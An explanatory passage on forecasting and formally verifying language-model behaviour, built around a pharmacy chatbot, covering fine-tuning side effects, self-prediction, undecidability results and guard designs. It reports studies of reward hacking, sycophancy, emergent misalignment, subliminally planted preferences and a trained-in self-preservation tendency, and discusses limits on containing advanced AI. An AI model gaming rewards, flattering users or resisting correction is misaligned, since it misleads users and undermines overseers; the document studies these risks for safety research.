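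The largest error was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They calculate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The pharmacy could use the same method by replaying last month's messages to a new model, and the forecast errors might be smaller if the chatbot uses no tools.

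### From one subject to another

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University showed in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026) that how a fine-tuned model answers questions on its training subject, which a developer can easily measure, often predicts how it will behave on other subjects. The researchers fine-tuned five models: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba, which has a different internal design from the rest. The training data taught either unsafe advice or sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user believes. They taught unsafe advice with examples about medicine or extreme sports, and tested it on subjects such as cooking, home repairs and computer security. They taught sycophancy with legal or medical examples, and tested it on subjects such as finance.

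For each run they measured the behaviour rate in-domain, p_ID, and out-of-domain, p_OOD. Across runs with different models and settings, the two rates approximately fit

Φ⁻¹(p_OOD) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_ID)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ is called the probit. The probit turns a rate of 50 per cent into 0, 90 per cent into 1.28 and 10 per cent into −1.28, and it stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The intercept α and slope β depend on the pair of subjects.

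Suppose, for illustration, that α is −0.3 and β is 0.8. If half of a model's medical answers are unsafe, the right-hand side is −0.3, which corresponds to 38 per cent of its home-repair answers being unsafe. If 90 per cent of the medical answers are unsafe, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.73, which corresponds to about 77 per cent.

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to the results from all five models for each pair of subjects. In all 14 pairs of their main comparison, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9). The learning rates ranged from one too small to teach the model anything to one a million times larger, so the behaviour rates covered almost the whole scale. A line can fit such a wide range well and still be far off for individual runs.

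A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. The median R² was then 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice had a negative R², meaning the line predicted worse than always guessing the fifth model's own average. OLMo was the clearest exception. When trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, it had a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

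A prediction with an error of 10 points can still separate a slight problem from a severe one, but a pharmacy could not use it to find out whether its model gives a dose in 1 per cent of conversations or in 0.1 per cent. The experiments also used a single random seed, so they do not show how far a repeated run would fall from the line.

The rates depend heavily on the judge. Of the same medical and home-repair answers, 25.4 per cent were unsafe by the main judge's definition, and 4.3 per cent were misaligned by the stricter definition from the original work on insecure code. The relation between the rates in the two subjects was close to a straight line under both definitions, with similar slopes. A developer therefore has to use the same judge to fit the line and make the forecast.

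Ordinary precautions, such as changing the learning rate, the length of training or the size of the LoRA tables, mostly moved a model along the line, so a model that gave less unsafe advice on other subjects had also learned less of the trained behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues changed the slope by training only three consecutive layers and freezing the rest. When they trained the last three layers instead of the first three, the slope for unsafe advice was lower in all ten pairs of subjects and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

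A lower slope reduces the out-of-domain rate most when the model has learned the behaviour well. In the illustration above, reducing β from 0.8 to 0.4 would cut the out-of-domain rate from 77 to 58 per cent for a model at 90 per cent in-domain, but would change nothing for a model at 50 per cent. The measurements follow this pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs that had almost the same in-domain rate, one with the first layers trained and one with the last. Training the last layers instead of the first lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points across all pairs, and by a median of 28 points among pairs with in-domain rates of at least 50 per cent.

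Sycophancy spread equally far whichever layers were trained. Nobody yet knows why depth matters for unsafe advice. The slope fell steadily with depth in fine-tuning but not in steering, which produced the most unsafe answers in the middle layers. These steering results count against the natural guess that the early layers hold the general trait.

### From one trait to another

Fine-tuning for one trait can also change others. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation and care for the user, in three models. They trained each model on 50 answers that showed one trait, measured how much all the others changed, and tested several ways of predicting those changes. They scored each prediction by rank correlation, which is 1 if the prediction puts all the changes in the right order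 and 0 if it does no better than chance.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning applied to the other two models | 0.71 |
| The same model, instructed to show the trait but not trained | 0.58 |
| The model's average change when trained for other traits | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| The model's change after training on neutral answers | 0.34 |
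| Correlations between the same traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

Experiments thus gave better predictions than reasoning, whether by a leading language model or from human psychology. Some side effects would be hard to guess. Training for cooperation made all three models comply more often with harmful requests, and training a model to claim that it is sentient strengthened its tendency towards self-preservation.

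Much of the change had little to do with the trait the researchers were training. Fine-tuning tended to move Qwen3.5-9B back towards its base model whatever the examples contained, as if it undid part of the earlier training. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that during fine-tuning on data with no intended preference, the probability that a model would name a particular animal as its favourite rose and fell irregularly. It fluctuated more for animals the model had named more often at the start (correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings). This makes it possible to forecast how unstable a preference will be, but not which way it will move. It also means a developer should compare a fine-tuned model with one trained on neutral data as well as with the starting model.

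Running the same fine-tuning on other models still requires training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tried to forecast the side effects of fine-tuning from a model's internal representations before training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, trained four base models on one value at a time, and measured how often each trained model acted on the other values when two values conflicted. They wanted to know whether values with similar representations before training also change together.

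Similarity between written descriptions of the values was almost useless for prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods that used the model's internal states reached 0.45. One of these methods uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal state when it reads answers that show a trait and its average internal state when it reads answers that show the opposite. If the vectors for two values point in similar directions, training on one value should strengthen the other.

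The forecasts relied on similarity, which is the same in both directions, so they could not perfectly predict side effects that differ by direction. According to Liu and colleagues, the highest possible score for any symmetric measure was 0.89. The score of 0.45 is well below that but clearly better than reading the descriptions, which is how developers mostly have to judge whether two values will interfere with each other.

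Persona vectors can support forecasts only if they stay meaningful as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that they do, because directions extracted early in pretraining could still steer the same traits after the later stages of training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used the vectors to map which traits open models show readily and which they resist, and found that the standard method produced no vector for some traits. The paper does not establish whether such a map remains valid after fine-tuning.

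### Forecasts from the training data

In *From Data to Behavior* (February 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues proposed a way to forecast how a dataset will change a model's behaviour before training on it. They run the original model on the dataset's examples and average its internal states at the last token of each one. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's internal states while it answers test questions, and treat its answers as a forecast of what the fine-tuned model would say. On one graphics processor, this took about 450 seconds for a Qwen model, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

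The datasets carried a hidden preference, for example for pandas, of the kind that spreads by subliminal learning. Keyword searches and a check by GPT-4o did not detect it. With Qwen2.5-32B, the new method correctly predicted the direction of the change but greatly underestimated its size. It predicted that the trained model would name the panda in 23.2 per cent of answers, and the actual figure was 63.4 per cent. Results for the smaller Qwen3-14B were mixed.

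| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

For New York, even the predicted direction was wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also almost eliminated the model's preference for the city, so the cause may have been the kind of drift that Hunter and colleagues describe, which an average over the training examples would not capture. The researchers tried a range of multiples and reported the one that gave the best result. A developer who has not yet trained the model cannot choose the multiple this way, so the accuracy in practice could well be lower.

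*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) is a larger test, with more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure clearly more than harmless fine-tuning does. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5.

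Leading language models that simply read 100 of the examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The researchers' own system scored 0.801 on models and datasets that it had not seen before. It combines four numbers in a simple statistical formula:

- how often this kind of failure has increased in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how strongly the dataset pushes a model towards this failure, as scored by a language model that has inspected it;
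- the highest such score for any of the failures, as a measure of how harmful the dataset is in general;
- how often the model already shows the failure before training.

The formula gave much more weight to the dataset's general harmfulness than to its score for the specific failure. This fits the idea that fine-tuning often strengthens a broad trait, and suggests that the system is better at detecting a dangerous dataset than at predicting which harm it will cause. In a test with equal numbers of increases and non-increases, the system was right 69.7 per cent of the time.

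GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance on that balanced test, although it was good at matching datasets to side effects in the study by Ye and colleagues. They had selected datasets with strong effects and asked which effects each had, while Chen and colleagues asked whether an effect would be large enough to count. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers as the formula, its AUROC rose to 0.785, but its probabilities were still much less accurate than the formula's. Language models seem to have more trouble judging whether there is enough evidence than finding it.

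All these failures were measured with multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues also used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset. The resulting models usually did better on such questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was too small to confirm.

### Particular prompts and facts

The prompts that bring out emergent misalignment are mostly those that resemble the training data, and Li and colleagues could measure this resemblance in the model before fine-tuning. They recorded the model's internal states for the training examples and for 822 test prompts, then calculated each prompt's distance from the average of the examples. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with close to zero before it.

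These correlations are for groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, not for single prompts, and averaging within a group removes much of the noise. The researchers reported the best layer for each model, though many other layers gave similar results. When they paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to it, distance alone did not predict how the answers would change. To predict this, they had to use the behaviour of already fine-tuned models to find a direction along which harmfulness increased.

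When a model is fine-tuned on facts, it is possible to make forecasts about individual ones. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught a Llama model the codes that a medical dictionary assigns to 800 symptoms and other features of disease, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times with random sampling. If at least one answer was right, they counted the fact as latent knowledge, meaning the model had stored it but did not reliably produce it.

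After 20 passes through the data, the model had learned 98.4 per cent of the facts it had latent knowledge of and 69.7 per cent of the others. It also learned the latent facts sooner, after 2.9 passes on average instead of 11.4. At any point in training, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a remaining fact next if that fact was latent. The overall success rate of 71.9 per cent implies that fewer than a tenth of the facts were latent, so for most facts the test could show only that the model had around a 70 per cent chance of learning them.

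In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 codes from a genetics dictionary and tested it on others that they had left out. It learned to give only 5.8 per cent of the omitted codes correctly, again more often when they were latent. A pharmacy that wants its model to give 1,000 product codes correctly should therefore include all 1,000 in the training data. The model may also lose codes that it gave correctly before training. This happened more often to codes missing from the training data than to codes included in it, but the result rests on only 43 codes.

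### Whether a model can forecast itself

Asking a model how it will behave would take much less work than measuring its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) tests whether models can predict their own behaviour, using nine evaluations and models from six laboratories. In one evaluation, a model answers a question correctly and the user objects. The researchers record how often the model gives up the right answer in each of many school and university subjects, then ask it to predict these rates.

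When models predicted their own behaviour from a general description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their real behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were given the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. The measured behaviour of other models was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. The models' predictions evidently reflect something about how AI assistants behave, but little that is specific to each model. Their predictions about themselves were also too favourable, and on harmful behaviours were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions about AI agents in general.

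This result also held for better models. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved the models' predictions of that behaviour, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours.

Some earlier results are more favourable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Binder and colleagues, who found that a model trained to predict its own answers does so better than another model trained to predict the same answers. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model to begin its replies to 500 questions with particular words. The model could then often predict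 its first word without being trained to do so. However, it had only 50 words to choose from, and a first word is much easier to predict than whether a model will give in to an insistent customer.

Models are no better at predicting the effects of their own fine-tuning. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the models' forecasts had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. The models being fine-tuned were weaker than the leading models used as outside forecasters, so this may reflect a general lack of forecasting skill rather than a particular difficulty in predicting their own behaviour.

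### Whether the model will succeed at a given task

Zhou and colleagues, who recommend forecasting whether an output will be acceptable rather than how it will be worded, propose making such forecasts the central aim of a field they call Predictable AI. They define the unpredictability of a system as the smallest average penalty that a forecaster can achieve:

U = min over p̂ in F_b of E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)]

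Here i is the input, s the system and u the user. V is the outcome, and v is its actual value, 1 if the result was acceptable and 0 if it was not. The forecaster p̂ gives the probability of each outcome, and S is a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, such as the squared difference between forecast and result. F_b is the set of forecasters that can run within a computing budget b, so a company with a large computer may be able to predict a system that a customer with only a phone cannot.

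Suppose a model's replies are acceptable 70 per cent of the time and its failures are completely random. The best possible forecast is then always 0.7, and its average squared-error penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which no amount of resources can reduce. If the model instead failed on every message written in Portuguese and on no others, a forecaster that recognises Portuguese could reduce the penalty to zero, although the model would still fail 30 per cent of the time.

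The forecaster can be a person, the system itself or a separate model trained on records of past successes and failures. The pharmacy could let the chatbot answer only when the forecast probability of an acceptable reply is at least 99 per cent and send every other message to a pharmacist. Zhou and colleagues argue that developers should prioritise predictability over performance, but their definition of a safe operating range requires both that the system succeed often enough within the range and that the forecasts there be accurate enough.

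In 2024, Lexin Zhou and several of the same researchers reported in Nature that the language models of the time failed less often on tasks that people found easier, but could not be relied on to avoid failure in any range of difficulty, even among the easiest tasks. This made it unsafe to forecast their performance the way people tend to, by assuming that a system which solves hard problems will also solve easy ones.

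The best models now make far fewer such errors, as their scores on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam* indicate. How hard people find a question is still a poor guide to where the remaining errors occur, but these errors cluster enough that a forecaster shown earlier failures could predict many later ones.

Blandfort and Pawar's measurements suggest that such a forecaster is more likely to work for capability than for rule-following. On a capability test, other models' average results predicted which subjects a given model would do badly on, with a correlation of 0.83. On two tests of whether agents follow their given policies, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.38, because the models differed much more in when they broke the rules. The pharmacy could therefore use other models' records to estimate which questions about medicines its chatbot will get wrong, but it would need records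 of the chatbot's own behaviour to estimate when the chatbot will break the rule against giving doses.

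## Whether a model's behaviour can be proved correct

Even a good forecast of how often the pharmacy's model gives a dose has a margin of error. A proof that it never does would make the forecast unnecessary. Several researchers argue that old theorems about computation rule out such proofs for AI systems. The theorems are correct, but they rule out only a single procedure that works for every possible program, and the pharmacy needs a proof for just one model. The main obstacles to that proof are the size of the calculation and the lack of an exact definition of "giving a dose".

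### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will finish or run forever on any given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose a program H could determine whether any program halts on any given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D receives its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it doesn't halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

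Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a checker could tell, for any chatbot program, whether it will ever give a dose. For any program M and input w, a programmer can write a chatbot that responds to every message by running M on w, ignoring the result and then replying "Take 500 mg". If M halts on w, the chatbot gives a dose. If M runs forever, the chatbot never replies, so it never gives one. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether M halts on w. No algorithm can work that out in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

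The same construction works for alignment if alignment means following a rule about which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also gives a version closer to Turing's proof. In this version, a hypothetical model contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on its own code. The model produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well otherwise, so the verdict is always wrong.

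*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, derives two well-known claims from Rice's theorem. One is that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligent system by recognising its harmful intentions in advance, and the other is that verifying software and intelligent agents has fundamental limits. The survey also covers limits on inferring rules from finite data, on telling apart systems that look the same from outside, on satisfying several goals at once, and on computing power.

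Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits on deduction "deny 100%-guarantees for security". They warn that some of the theorems rest on implicit assumptions, and in their table they mark several results about AI as unproved or as proved only under special conditions. For example, they list the claim that humans cannot control advanced AI as proved "under degenerate conditions". Their conclusion about guarantees is too broad if it covers individual systems, because Rice's theorem doesn't apply to individual systems.

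### What Rice's theorem leaves open

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) stresses that the theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program has a property. A one-line program that answers every message with "Please ask the pharmacist" never gives a dose, and anyone can prove this by reading it. The theorem also allows a checker that is sound but not complete, meaning that it works on all programs and never gives a wrong answer, but may sometimes answer "unknown".

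Decidability is trivial for a question about a single program. "Does this model ever give a dose?" has one correct answer, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" must be right. Finding out which one is right requires a proof.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem states that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and listable by a computer, some true statements cannot be proved from it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, infers that a system may be safe even if no proof of its safety exists. This could happen with a program that handles infinitely many inputs, but not with a model that has finitely many inputs and always stops, because checking every input would itself be a proof, however long.

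Fox also questions whether Rice's theorem covers the properties people care about. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used the theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system would harm people. Fox replies that containing a system depends partly on how it computes. For example, a program could write a secret into its memory, erase the secret and then output something harmless. Anyone watching the memory would still learn the secret.

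Rice's theorem doesn't directly cover properties that involve a program's internal workings, and some of these are decidable. For instance, trying every possible input up to a limited length is enough to check whether a program always halts within 100 steps, because the program can't read any further in that many steps. But Fox proves that other properties of this kind are undecidable. The objection wouldn't help the pharmacy much anyway, since the pharmacy's rule concerns replies, which Rice's theorem does cover.

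### Models that always halt

The theorem does not apply to language models on their own, because it holds only for programs that may run forever. A model computes each token with a fixed number of arithmetic operations, and serving software limits the length of each reply. If the context is limited and the numbers have limited precision, there are finitely many prompts and finitely many possible replies to each. Melo and colleagues point out that someone could therefore check all 2^L inputs of L bits. The same procedure would work for every such model, so even the general question is decidable for them.

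Agents are harder to classify. An agent program calls the model repeatedly, stores notes and feeds them back, and may have no fixed stopping point. With unlimited storage, such a loop can carry out any computation, as Lewandowski and colleagues showed for a Llama 4 model, and Rice's theorem then applies to agents as a class. Real storage is finite, however, and a machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it receives no new input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2^M steps and then repeat itself, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. Melo and colleagues reply that analysing a computer this way takes a much larger computer, and that a still larger one would have to check that computer.

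*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (journal version 2025) proposes building systems that are certain to halt. A counter could force an agent into a final state after a set number of steps, or designers could combine components already proved safe, using only operations that preserve safety.

Halting makes it possible in principle to check a system, but it doesn't guarantee that the system is safe or that the check is practical. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for about 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. A million computers, each performing a billion steps a second, would need about 38 years to run 2^80 steps. Even if each step could check a whole prompt, that would be enough to check every four-token prompt from K2-Horizon's vocabulary, but not all five-token prompts.

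### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and self-modifying systems

In June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita answered Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem concerns finite structures, such as a grid that records the contents of a computer's memory at each moment. For any program M, one can write a logical sentence that describes a complete run of M. This sentence is true of some finite grid if M halts, and of none if M runs forever. An algorithm that could tell whether any sentence is true of every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem. Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no such algorithm exists.

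Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite machines does not remove the obstacle, because no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. But he states in the same corollary that certifying safety for "any specific, fixed finite structure is decidable, by exhaustive search". His impossibility result therefore applies only to a single method for all finite systems. It does not apply to the pharmacy's model, which runs on particular hardware with a particular memory limit.

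He adds that for fixed systems, the search can take an enormous amount of computation. In the worst case the task is PSPACE-hard, which means a fast general method for it would also give a fast way to solve every problem that computers can solve with a moderate amount of memory. He also writes that if PSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution, some safety specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential time. This doesn't follow, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential.

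He also considers systems that rewrite their own code. He represents one round of rewriting as a function that turns each program into its successor, and proves that for certain such functions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether rewriting will change its safety status. From this he infers that even for a system known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be safe.

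His own example does not support that inference. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ produces a successor that answers only the input 0. Anyone who knows that the present program is safe therefore also knows that its successor is unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the present program is safe.

The inference does hold for some other kinds of rewriting. Suppose that safety depends only on the reply to message 0, and that Φ makes the old reply to message 1 the new reply to message 0. Then we can't infer anything about the successor's safety from the present program's safety, and no algorithm can work out every program's reply to message 1. Like Rice's theorem, this is a result about all programs. A self-modifying system with a fixed amount of memory stores its code in that memory, so it is still one finite machine, and an exhaustive search could cover its future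 versions too.

Developers can also refuse any change that doesn't come with a proof of safety. If the first version is safe and a correct checker approves each change, every later version is safe too. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method, called proof-carrying code, and notes that it blocks some safe actions because their proofs are too complex. The checker can be much simpler than the system that writes the proofs, as Lean is simpler than AlphaProof, whose proofs it checks. This weakens his argument that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI that nobody can verify.

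### Networks that people can verify

A proof about a neural network cannot rely on trying every input. Much of the research concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so each unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether it breaks a rule anywhere in a given region of inputs. But a network with n units can have up to 2^n such patterns.

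Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, cite an earlier proof that verifying such networks is NP-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a, or not b, or c". Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can test this condition by computing

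1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the condition is true and 0 if none is. A final unit adds the results for all the conditions, and extra units can restrict a, b and c to values close to 0 or 1. Proving that the total is always below the number of conditions then amounts to proving that the 3-SAT problem has no solution. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore give a fast way to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the large class called NP.

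Whether fast methods for these problems exist is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Researchers often made a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so lower bounds on verification time that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support. Vorobyov and Ilyushin had written that June that NP-completeness in practice forces any verifier that always reaches an answer to use a search that is exponential in the worst case, but NP-completeness alone does not establish this.

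The refutation doesn't make large networks easy to verify. Translating a network into a 3-SAT problem can make the problem much larger, which may cancel the gain in speed. Even a method that is faster than exponential can be far too slow. One that took 2^√n steps for a network of n units would need 2^1000 steps for a million units.

Verification programs save work by calculating limits on each unit's output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example in which the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds these to give z. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so treating them separately shows only that z lies between −4 and 4. Keeping track of how they depend on the inputs shows that z = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Only the second method could prove that z never reaches 3. If the limits are still too loose, the program splits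 the problem into cases, such as one with a unit on and one with it off, and tries again.

These methods have produced proofs, but for networks far smaller than leading language models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin fully verified a property of an image classifier that sorts small pictures into 100 categories. They also calculated limits for a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units and about a billion weights, but this tested memory use and did not prove that the network did anything useful.

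*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which researchers compare verification programs. In 2026, programs earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. One set of problems uses VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. The largest K2-Horizon model has more than 2,700 times as many weights.

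The statements to be proved are also much narrower than the pharmacy's rule. A typical one is that a classifier gives one particular picture the same label as every picture whose pixels differ from it by at most a small amount. Such a statement is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a comparable formula for all the ways a customer might ask for a dose.

Rounding is a further problem, because many verification methods treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the running network rounds its results. The competition's organisers had to specify the software version and type of processor used to judge whether an alleged counterexample was real, and they acknowledge that borderline cases could be judged differently with other software or processors. A proof about the pharmacy's model would have to cover the rounding on the provider's server, including any changes that server load causes.

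*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that verification of language models still relies mainly on probing and testing. It proposes translating transformers, the networks behind most language models, into weighted automata, which are simpler machines that mathematicians already have methods to analyse. Its contributions include a statistical method for telling whether two models produce the same distribution of outputs, within a chosen tolerance. This could help detect whether a provider has changed a model, but it wouldn't prove that either version obeys a rule.

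### Guarantees by construction

Engineers can sometimes guarantee a property without analysing the network. In constrained decoding, the software that selects each token removes every option that would break a required format.

Suppose the pharmacy wants its model to label each incoming message with a short record that ends in "urgent: true" or "urgent: false". The software tracks which tokens the format allows next. After "urgent:", it sets the score of every token except "true" and "false" to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the softmax gives the excluded tokens a probability of exactly zero. If the model originally gave "true" a probability of 1 per cent, "false" 3 per cent and everything else 96 per cent, the new probabilities are 25 per cent for "true" and 75 per cent for "false".

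The record will have the correct format whatever the model's weights are, even if they are random, provided that the software implements the rules correctly, never runs out of permitted tokens and leaves enough room to finish the record. All of this is ordinary code, which engineers know how to check. The claim that nothing about a language model's output can be guaranteed is therefore false for systems built this way.

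The label may still be wrong. If a parent writes that a child has swallowed a bottle of tablets, the software in this example will produce a correctly formatted "urgent: false" three times out of four. The format depends only on the text of the record, not on what happened to the child, so checking it can't establish whether the label is true.

To extend the method to truth, the software would need an exact rule for which statements are true. This is possible for some narrow subjects. If the pharmacy keeps a table of prices, the software can force the model to copy the price from it, and the answer will be as accurate as the table. But no such table covers everything a customer might ask about health. Harmlessness also lacks an exact rule, and it depends on the customer's message as well as the model's answer, since even a "Yes" can confirm a dangerous dose.

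Melo and colleagues propose a more general guarantee of this type. A "judge" program checks each input and the model's output, and if it rejects the output, the system sends a fixed acceptable reply instead. Every reply the system sends therefore passes the judge's check, provided that the model and the judge always halt. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the judge has to assess only one output at a time. Melo and colleagues recognise that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

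If the pharmacy used a second language model as the judge, the guarantee would be only that the second model had approved every reply, and it could make mistakes too. The fixed reply also has to be acceptable for every possible message. "Please ask the pharmacist" contains no dose, but it's a poor answer to someone describing an overdose at midnight.

The pharmacy could get an exact guarantee by letting the model choose only from 200 replies that pharmacists have written and checked. If no reply could count as giving or confirming a dose, whatever message it follows, the system can never break the rule. The model might still choose an unhelpful reply, and it couldn't answer questions the pharmacists hadn't anticipated. The more freedom the model has to write its own answers, the more the pharmacy depends on a specification that nobody has written.

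### A safety argument based on training

One could design the training so that a dangerous model is unlikely to result, instead of restricting a finished model's outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a mathematical argument of this kind for a proposed system called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, would estimate the probability that statements are true, without choosing actions or pursuing goals.

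The training data would separate established facts from reports of what people have said. "The drug is safe" would become "This company stated that the drug is safe", and the Predictor would have to estimate whether the statement is true. This is meant to make the Predictor explain human claims without imitating the motives behind them. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and chosen starting assumptions.

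A separate program, the Guardrail, would use the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm. If the estimated increase reached a set limit, the system would withhold the answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if the system would still add more than an accepted amount of risk with the Guardrail in place. The central theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

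Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping all possible Predictors by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share in any group. After training, the share in each group is therefore at most C × R, and so is the share across all groups. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a thousand.

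Bengio and colleagues list four ingredients of the full argument:

- Training does not increase the share of dangerous Predictors in any group by more than the factor C. The theorem itself formally needs only this condition.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss, so R is small.
- Training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. This excludes reinforcement learning based on such effects.
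- The data and the starting assumptions are neutral, so nobody has designed them to steer the system towards harm.

They also assume that a Predictor that matched its target exactly would be safe behind the Guardrail.

They expect R to be small mainly because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, with 100 wrong safety judgements for each. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

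The errors could well be related. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 of them and 1 per cent of Predictors had it, the share would be 1 per cent. Research on emergent misalignment gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because strengthening one internal direction made models give bad answers on many subjects at once. This shows that a harmful pattern can be broad without thousands of separate coincidences. It doesn't show that R would be large, because those models were trained very differently from the proposed Predictor.

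Nobody can currently calculate C or R. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among many trained and untrained ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. They also give requirements for preparing the training data, but no finished method for doing so.

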